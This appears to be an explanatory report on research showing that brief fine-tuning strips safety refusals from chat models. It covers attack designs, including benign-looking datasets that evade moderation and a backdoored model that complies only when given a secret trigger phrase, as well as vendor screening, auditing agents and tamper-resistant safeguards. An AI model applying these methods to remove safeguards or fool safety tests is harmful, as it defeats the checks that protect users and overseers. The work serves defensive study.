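# Ruoxi Jia and co-authors on fine-tuning APIs, open weights and safety

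## What the 2023 experiments found and what the authors recommended

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a particular use. Companies do it, for example, to make a general chatbot match the tone of their customer service or understand their documents better. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that brief fine-tuning removes much of what stops a chat model from helping with harmful requests, and that customers can cause this unintentionally. OpenAI had begun offering fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo that August, and Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning for custom products.

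The paper has seven authors. Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie of Princeton University and Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech, all doctoral students, led the work. Prateek Mittal of Princeton and Peter Henderson, then at Stanford University, jointly advised it. The other two are Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and Ruoxi Jia, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Virginia Tech and Zeng's doctoral adviser. In January 2024 the same seven people turned the findings into recommendations in a Stanford policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). Neither document states a separate view of Jia's, so the positions in them belong to the group.

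### How a chat model learns to refuse, and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far and its weights, a very large set of internal numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict text from the web. At this stage, the model continues any text it receives, whether or not the text is harmful.

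Two further kinds of training turn a pretrained language model into an assistant that declines some requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the result safety alignment and call a model trained this way an aligned model. The resulting safeguards are stored in the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes.

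Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama 2 and fine-tune them on their own machines. For a closed model, the vendor keeps the weights and offers a fine-tuning API. Customers upload examples, the vendor trains a custom copy of the model on them, and the customers use that copy over the internet. At the time of the experiments, OpenAI's service let customers choose only the data and the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset.

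The mathematics is the same on both routes. Each training example has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. Write θ for the weights of the aligned model, Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and *m* for the number of examples. Fine-tuning then looks for

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

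Fine-tuning searches for the change in the weights that makes the target answers as probable as possible. The term −log *p* is near zero when the model already gives an answer a high probability and large when the probability is tiny, so training pushes hardest on the answers the model currently gives a low probability. No part of the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse what it refused before, so that behavior survives only if the new data happens not to disturb it.

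### The design of the test

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest chat version of Llama 2, with Meta's official recipe. To measure safety, they wrote a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. The categories include malware, fraud, hate and harassment, physical harm, political campaigning and tailored financial advice.

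The researchers left a few uses that OpenAI's policy also restricted, such as medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, out of their benchmark because OpenAI's models already complied with most such requests. The benchmark therefore covers the prohibitions that vendors had trained their models to observe, so a drop in safety on it means that the models broke rules they used to follow.

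GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored each answer from 1 to 5 after being given the usage policy, the request, the answer and a rubric. The harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 requests whose answer got a 5. The authors had human raters check GPT-4's scores. They also kept the system prompt identical before and after each round of fine-tuning, so that a change in the rate could only come from the training. The system prompt differed between datasets, so the same model starts from slightly different rates in the results.

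### Three results

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Ten harmful examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Ten examples with no overtly harmful content | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 87.3% |
| Ten examples with no overtly harmful content | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | up to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
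| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |

After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on ten openly harmful examples, about 293 of its answers to the 330 test requests received the worst grade, up from about 6. The fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than memorizing particular answers. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same number of examples took five gradient steps, or adjustments of the weights. With a hundred examples, the share of Llama 2's answers that received the worst grade reached 80.0%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rose little further.

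For the second experiment, the authors wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic and that neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged. This method needed more passes through the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was only 7.3% after three epochs but reached 87.3% after ten. The brief later concluded that screening customers' data for harmful content cannot be enough by itself.

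The third experiment tested fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no attacker. One pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers that researchers commonly use to make models more helpful, multiplied GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by nearly six. A similar dataset, Dolly, raised the rate from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. Training Llama 2 to handle images with a dataset called LLaVA-Instruct raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%. Even after Alpaca, more than two thirds of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers did not receive the worst score. These shifts are much smaller than those an attacker achieves, but a customer who has done nothing unusual has no particular reason to look for them.

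The customer's training settings also affect how much safety is lost. In tests with Llama 2 on Alpaca, higher learning rates (larger adjustments per step) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more than the official settings did, while extra epochs did not reliably weaken it further. Safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than those in other categories in every benign fine-tuning case. The authors could not say why, but suspected either gaps in the vendors' safety data or a bias in the original training text.

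They tried one remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixing examples of refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. For Alpaca, the best result was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without the remedy. Both reduced rates were still far above the original model's.

The authors called their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual". It measures whether an answer breaks the policy, but not how much damage the answer could do, so a forbidden piece of financial advice counts as much as working malware. They wrote that judging whether the answers were realistic and practical would take experts in each domain. They did find that the fine-tuned models still performed well on harmless tasks and wrote fluent, high-quality harmful answers.

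### Why so little training is enough

Vendors spend heavily on safety training, and the experiments undid most of it in a few steps of fine-tuning. The 2023 authors guessed that safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model. Three of them, Qi, Mittal and Henderson, followed up on this guess with new co-authors, but without Jia. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins.

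Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The 2024 team also tested the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced each answer to start with a stock refusal phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Even without safety training, a model tends to continue such a phrase with a refusal, because that pattern is common in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by adjusting only the opening of an answer.

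A little probability shows what the shortcut leaves behind. The chance that a model gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is the chance of its first token times the chance of the rest given that first token:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it produces the first token of one, multiplied by the probability that it then continues. If the first probability is zero and the second is still 1, the model looks safe but will continue a harmful answer once something gets it past the first token. The team compared aligned models with their base versions on harmful answers, token by token, and found that they differed greatly over the first few tokens and far less afterwards. When an answer already began with a few tokens of harmful text, aligned models that had almost never complied produced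 harmful content more than half the time.

The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers for training do not write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse midway. Reinforcement learning grades the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples directly targets the weak spot, the opening words of the answer. The aligned model gives the opening words of a compliant answer a very low probability, so the loss, −log *p*, is largest there and the first updates mostly affect those tokens. When the 2024 team reran the 100-example experiment on Llama 2, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

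The team also tested the account with a training objective that limited changes to the first five tokens of an answer and left the rest nearly free. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the models gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning, and they still learned harmless tasks about as well as before. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter a great deal. The constraint helps only if whoever runs the training chooses to apply it.

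In a second intervention, the team trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful start, which extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer. Attacks that supply the first five tokens then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and ordinary fine-tuning did less damage to the model's safeguards. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still break them. Shallow safety training therefore seems to explain how quickly safeguards disappear better than why they can be removed at all.

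### Do ordinary datasets still weaken newer models?

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now old, and the result for ordinary data is the least safe to apply to newer models. Experiments in 2024 showed that a customer's harmless data can greatly weaken one model's safety and barely affect another's. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and a newer Google model, Gemma-1.1-7B, on three harmless tasks. Llama 2's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, 15.4% after database queries, and only 3.3% after school mathematics. Gemma started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% on all three. Training on openly harmful examples raised Gemma's share to 81.6%, and this attack worked about equally well against both models.

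More recent evidence on the mechanism comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which compared a new, staged form of safety training with direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. A standard method in 2026 therefore still left a lot of room for stronger suppression deeper in the answer. This makes it plausible that ordinary fine-tuning can still erode safeguards, but a measurement of depth cannot show by how much, and the Gemma figures are a reason not to assume the same losses as in 2023.

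### The four recommendations

The brief's first recommendation, which follows from the Alpaca result, is that vendors tell customers a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Otherwise a customer, such as the maker of a school app, may rely on safeguards that its own fine-tuning has removed.

The second recommendation was that policymakers encourage companies to share their safety methods with users of both open and closed models. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies kept these methods private even when they released their models, so a customer who wants to restore the safeguards after fine-tuning has to reinvent the methods. The authors objected to withholding them for competitive advantage. They also wrote that no existing remedy was foolproof, and in their own trial, mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data had recovered only part of the lost safety.

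Third, they asked for guidelines and legal protection for people who test AI systems for flaws. The guidelines were meant to restrain researchers as well as protect them, because the authors had seen colleagues publish links to real malicious websites and detailed descriptions of cyberattacks. They had also had to decide what to publish from their own work in 2023, when they released their code but shared the 330 requests only with verified researchers who asked for them.

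Finally, they asked policymakers to stop simply dividing models into open and closed, because, they argued, a closed model that customers can fine-tune has risks similar to those of an open one. Henderson had made the same case to general readers in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), where he suggested looking at how a company deploys a model.

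### What became of the protection for researchers

The third recommendation soon grew into a separate proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024), whose 23 authors included Jia, Zeng and Henderson. The paper started from the leading AI companies' terms of service, which prohibited most attempts to make a model misbehave, whatever the purpose. A researcher who tried could lose an account needed for other work or face a lawsuit, and companies had already suspended some researchers without warning or appeal. According to the paper, outsiders working under these conditions had discovered, among other things, that fine-tuning APIs can remove safeguards.

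They asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect the same research from account suspension, either by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Attackers could pose as researchers to get these protections. Legal protection would therefore depend on what a person actually did, which a court can examine afterwards. For the technical safe harbor, the authors conceded that it is difficult to tell attackers from researchers, and hoped that independent third parties could help.

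According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a Knight First Amendment Institute blog post by eight of the authors, OpenAI read a draft and widened its existing safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Other companies did not follow quickly. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies were still discouraging safety research with the implicit threat of a ban.

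In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a parallel attempt to change the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Petitioners had asked for one to cover research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had supported an exemption. The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research mattered. But in remarks quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she reasoned that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section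 1201. Her view matches that of Longpre and colleagues, who had aimed their main proposal at the companies.

The idea returned in January 2026 as an industry standard, when HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their systems, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI picks the members of its network of testers. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good faith as testing information systems for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability. That definition is an awkward fit for research like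 the 2023 study, which looked for harmful answers rather than a way into anyone's computers.

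## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the comparison with open weights

The recommendation to stop simply dividing models into open and closed is based on a comparison of OpenAI's fine-tuning service with Llama 2. Qi and colleagues observed in 2023 that regulators had mostly been discussing powerful models that outsiders could not modify. If outsiders cannot modify a model, a vendor that keeps the weights private also keeps control of the safeguards. They argued that offering a fine-tuning API gives up much of this control and brings a closed model's risk close to an open model's.

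Henderson and colleagues put the comparison more strongly in the policy brief than in the paper. In the brief, they wrote that removing safeguards is "just as easy and affordable" for closed models as for open ones, and that closed models which customers can fine-tune carry "the same risks". They allowed only that closed models might prove easier to protect in the future. In the paper, the same seven people had written that fine-tuning APIs bring the two kinds of model "closer" in risk. They added that closed vendors have "far more control over the training process" and should use it.

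These statements are compatible because one concerns how easily someone can remove a safeguard and the other concerns what the vendor can do about it. The 2023 evidence on how easily safeguards can be removed is strong. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo more than those of Llama 2, for less than $0.20, and the attacker needed no hardware of their own. The value of the vendor's extra control is harder to judge. A vendor can screen the training data, add its own examples, test the finished model, monitor how customers use it and shut it off. Meta can do none of this to a copy of Llama 2 on someone else's computer. Qi and colleagues suggested that open-weight licenses could require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, but they acknowledged that such terms can be difficult to enforce against an adversary.

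### Screening customers' data

OpenAI screened training data from the start of its fine-tuning service. Its August 2023 announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, described two filters: the Moderation API, which classifies text as harmful or not, and a second system that used GPT-4. But when Qi and colleagues submitted 100 openly harmful examples, the service flagged none of them.

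The authors ran the same examples through other tools. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the harmful answers. Of two widely used toxicity filters, Perspective API flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. The authors' own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the worst score. A screen that used GPT-4 could therefore have caught this dataset in 2023, and OpenAI already had one in place. The authors guessed that the company had set its screen to flag much less, which would wrongly reject fewer honest customers but let more attackers through.

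A stricter screen would still have let through the ten examples with no overtly harmful content, as well as Alpaca. Qi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could exploit this by looking for the harmless datasets that do the most damage.

Screening also reduces privacy, because the vendor has to inspect whatever the customer uploads, which for a business may be customer correspondence or internal documents. Qi and colleagues raised concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and Henderson and colleagues warned that better protection for closed models could mean automated inspection of all customer data. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to show its data to anyone.

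### Adding refusals during training

A vendor can also mix refusals into every customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their full results cover three datasets and several amounts of added refusals. The percentages are harmfulness rates after fine-tuning, with the number of added refusals in brackets.

| Customer's data | No refusals added | Refusals added |
|---|---|---|
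| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10), 26.4% (50), 23.0% (100) |
| Ten examples with no overtly harmful content | 87.3% | 43.3% (3), 40.0% (5), 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% (250), 19.7% (500), 22.1% (1,000) |

The method helped in every case. It worked best on the ten examples that no screen had caught, so it can make up for some of what data moderation misses. With the other two datasets, adding more refusals soon stopped helping much. Nearly all the improvement on the harmful examples came from the first 50 refusals, and on Alpaca, 1,000 refusals did slightly worse than 500. The authors were not surprised that the fine-tuned models were still less safe than the original, because OpenAI had trained the original with human feedback, while the added refusals only gave the models answers to imitate.

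A closed vendor can make the refusals compulsory, whereas people who fine-tune open weights decide for themselves whether to add them. The authors suggested that developers of open-source training software could include the refusals by default, but anyone who wants a model without safeguards can turn that default off.

### Testing the finished model

The other obvious check is to test a fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Qi and colleagues recommended this and then showed how an attacker could defeat it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of harmful examples and refusals so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate on the standard benchmark was 4.2%, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but rose to 63.3% when the phrase was added. A vendor that ran only the standard benchmark would probably have approved the model.

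Before publishing, the authors told OpenAI their findings. They wrote that discussions about making fine-tuning safer were continuing and that the company might add protections that had not been in place during their experiments. OpenAI later did add protections. In August 2024, it told customers in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o* (2024) that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. The announcement did not connect these protections to the authors' disclosure.

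According to OpenAI's later documentation, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each newly fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and illicit acts. Each category has a minimum pass rate for the model's answers. If the model falls below it in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests, since its checks may not cover everything that matters for a particular use.

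OpenAI's 13 categories only partly match the weaknesses found in the 2023 experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning had done the most damage to safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, none of which has its own category. The category for illicit acts presumably covers malware and fraud, but political campaigning has no clear place.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and checks fine-tuning jobs twice. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company first scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and refuses to deploy it if harmful answers are too frequent. Both checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. This list is narrower than OpenAI's and has no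 category for malware or fraud.

Microsoft's documentation does more to address the privacy objection. Microsoft runs the checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service. It does not store training data for these checks, and it keeps only the decision on whether the customer may deploy the model. Software still reads everything the customer uploads, but Microsoft keeps much less of it.

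Neither company's documentation gives the thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model that lost as much safety as GPT-3.5 Turbo did after fine-tuning on Alpaca would pass.

Stricter checks have also brought complaints. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a dataset as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini, although the same data had trained GPT-3.5 without trouble. The customer had run every entry through OpenAI's moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and it had flagged nothing. Another developer complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

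Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether these blocks were wrong. The ten disguised examples from 2023 would have passed the same kind of test, so a clean result from a moderation tool does not prove that a dataset is harmless. But the error message in the thread did not identify the examples at fault, so an honest customer with a clean result would not know which ones to fix. A fuller explanation would help that customer, but it would also help an attacker get around the screen.

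### An auditor that compares the data and the model

Data screens check one example at a time, and standard tests use the same questions for every model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. They gave their auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a set of tools and told it to investigate a fine-tuning job as a human reviewer might. The auditor could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning, write and run code, and run the 330-request benchmark from the 2023 paper. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

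The auditor could also adapt the benchmark to what it found in the training data. Several models in the study looked fairly safe on the standard questions and gave harmful answers only to requests in a particular form. An auditor that has read the training data may be able to work out that form and test for it, which addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues had demonstrated with their secret phrase.

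The team fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight with known attacks and five with harmless data, and audited each one 20 times. The attacks got past the service's existing defenses, so researchers could still remove safeguards there two years after the disclosure.

The auditor, using all its tools, detected the attack in 56.2% of audits when the threshold was set so that 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm. At the same false-alarm rate, running the standard benchmark alone detected 19.4%, and reading individual training examples alone detected 23.1%.

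The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because the team ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so it represents a single false alarm. When they allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. With a smaller set, which lacked the dataset summary and the ability to run code, detection was 45.3% with no false alarms. The rates could be quite different on a service with thousands of customers and much more varied data.

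Even if the rates held, a vendor would have a hard time acting on the results automatically. If 100 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were attacks, the auditor would catch about 56 and also flag about 99 legitimate jobs, so most of the flagged customers would be innocent. The auditor would be more useful for choosing which jobs a person should review.

Some false alarms may also point to real problems with the model. Egler and colleagues attributed part of the error to harmless datasets that had weakened a model's safeguards, as Alpaca did in 2023. In those cases the auditor was wrong about the customer's intentions, but a vendor might well want to warn the customer that the model had become less safe.

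### The end of OpenAI's service

A vendor's most drastic option is to stop offering fine-tuning, and OpenAI is now doing so. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the company closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it. On July 2 it stopped accepting training jobs from customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

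Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they were made from. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use it, although OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model available for longer. In May, a participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months' notice before the GPT-4.1 models shut down. OpenAI announced the date on October 14, three months before the shutdown.

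OpenAI's stated reasons had nothing to do with safety. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quoted an email to developers in which OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Customers increasingly get the results they want by writing better instructions instead of changing the weights. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for managing AI coding agents and benefits from a move away from retraining, but the quoted words are OpenAI's. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer posted another part of the email, which gives the dates but no reasons, and suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. Neither extract suggests that the company had come to agree with the 2023 authors about the risk.

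OpenAI's models can be fine-tuned for longer through Microsoft, whose June 2026 schedule lets existing customers keep training several of them well into 2027.

| Service and models | New training ends | Fine-tuned models stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | January 6, 2027 | January 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | April 1, 2027, at the earliest | October 1, 2027 |
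| Microsoft: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | April 14, 2027, at the earliest | October 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft: o4-mini | April 16, 2027, at the earliest | October 16, 2027 |

In May 2026, Microsoft also announced the general release of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but restricted access to approved customers. This method trains a model by grading its answers instead of giving it target answers.

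Other closed vendors have been cautious about which models they let customers change. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* listed two models as available for fine-tuning with safety measures in place: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, an older, smaller model offered through Amazon. Sawers reported that Google and Anthropic models were still available for fine-tuning in May 2026. At about the same time, the newsletter article *Models are plateauing, Capabilities are becoming a commodity* described Google as the only major lab offering self-serve fine-tuning of a current closed model. In January 2024, Henderson and colleagues had named six companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced it.

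The closure also shows where the brief's claim that the risks are the same is weakest. If a customer used OpenAI's service to strip the safeguards from a copy of GPT-4o, that copy will normally stop working on January 14 along with all the others, whether or not OpenAI noticed it. Meta cannot recall a copy of Llama 2 that someone altered in 2023. But honest OpenAI customers lose their models on the same day. Those who still need a fine-tuned model may train an open-weight one, such as OpenAI's own gpt-oss, on their own machines, where no vendor screens the data or tests the result.

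## Open-weight models and safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the checks that a closed vendor can run on its customers. Meta encouraged developers to fine-tune Llama 2. To keep the results safe, it relied on a license that restricted how people could use the model and a guide to responsible use.

The 2023 proposal to write safety checks into such licenses also covered training methods. A license might require developers to mix refusals into the training data or add a KL regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalizes drift from the model's original answers to a set of harmful test requests.

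A school software company would probably comply with such a license, but an attacker would ignore it. Because enforcement is difficult, the authors concluded that more investment should go into safety mechanisms that are hard to remove. In the policy brief, Henderson and colleagues listed "self-destructing models" and filtering the original model's training data as two approaches that need no enforcement and that the developer completes before release.

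### Training against simulated tampering

Henderson had worked on self-destructing models with a different group of co-authors that did not include Jia. Their method repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful task, then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning works badly. They applied it to BERT-style models, a small, older type that analyzes text rather than writing it.

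Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed the idea for chat models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In their main experiments, that model was a version of Llama 3 whose internal processing they had scrambled for text related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

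They then ran 750 rounds of further training. In each round, TAR simulates attackers fine-tuning the model for 64 steps and measures how much of the forbidden knowledge returns. It then changes the original weights to make those attacks less successful. The training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T\big(A_k(\theta)\big) + \beta\, R(\theta)$$

Here *K* is the number of simulated attacks in a round, and *A*ₖ(θ) denotes the weights after attack *k*. The first term averages a loss *T* over these attacks, and *T* is small when the model still performs badly on the forbidden material after an attack. The second term, *R*, is small when the model still works normally on harmless data before any attack. The coefficients α and β balance the two terms. Computing exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps may not be feasible,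 so TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

The self-destructing method was designed to maximize the attacker's prediction error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. TAR instead trains the model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens when attacked. By the end of training, this blocked the simulated attacks over their full length.

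The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that serves as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. On the biosecurity questions, unprotected Llama 3 scored 70.5% and the TAR version 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, typically 500 steps long, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, while the score of the model protected by the best earlier method rose to 61.3%. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three weapons domains.

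TAR did much less to protect refusals, the kind of safeguard that fine-tuning removed in 2023. After tampering, prompts designed to get around refusals worked 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering harmful material out of pretraining data is meant to leave less for an attacker to recover through fine-tuning. The 2023 authors thought that stricter data selection could reduce the scope and severity of harmful behavior but not prevent it completely. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological threats by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

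Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a specialist word list. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A more selective version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to training computation, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

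The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training had lasted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the safeguards added after training. This is the most encouraging result so far for customers with no bad intentions, because the protection did not depend on what they knew or did.

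Filtering has a narrower purpose than refusal training. It suits dangers that depend on specialist knowledge, and is less suited to those that don't, such as fraudulent emails, which a model can write without having read rare documents. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt. Adding a second type of safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood every test. The team also taught the models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

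Some large developers have mentioned filtering their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### What outside testers found

Four of the 2023 authors, though not Jia, helped test whether the new safeguards lasted. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR's developers had claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. RepNoise is meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into noise, and its developers had reported that a treated Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

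The testers repeated several of the original experiments with the original code, running each five times with the training examples shuffled differently. The published results were within the range they observed, but the worst runs were much worse than those results. In each of the three 1,000-step attacks on TAR that they repeated, at least one run raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of unprotected Llama 3. At two of the training settings, RepNoise's worst runs left the model about as harmful as unprotected Llama 2 after the same attack.

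Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples also largely restored the harmful answers that RepNoise was meant to remove, so the information had apparently stayed in the model. A safeguard that fails this way offers little protection to ordinary customers and even less against attackers.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original evaluation of TAR had missed. They compared Llama 3 with an updated TAR version designed to restrict biological weapons knowledge:

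| Test | Llama 3 | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming, tasks solved | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| The 330 harmful requests from 2023, harmful answers | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often produced nonsense, even when the testers asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It had also become more willing to answer other harmful requests. The testers suspected that training the model to have one safeguard had weakened another, much as ordinary fine-tuning had done in 2023.

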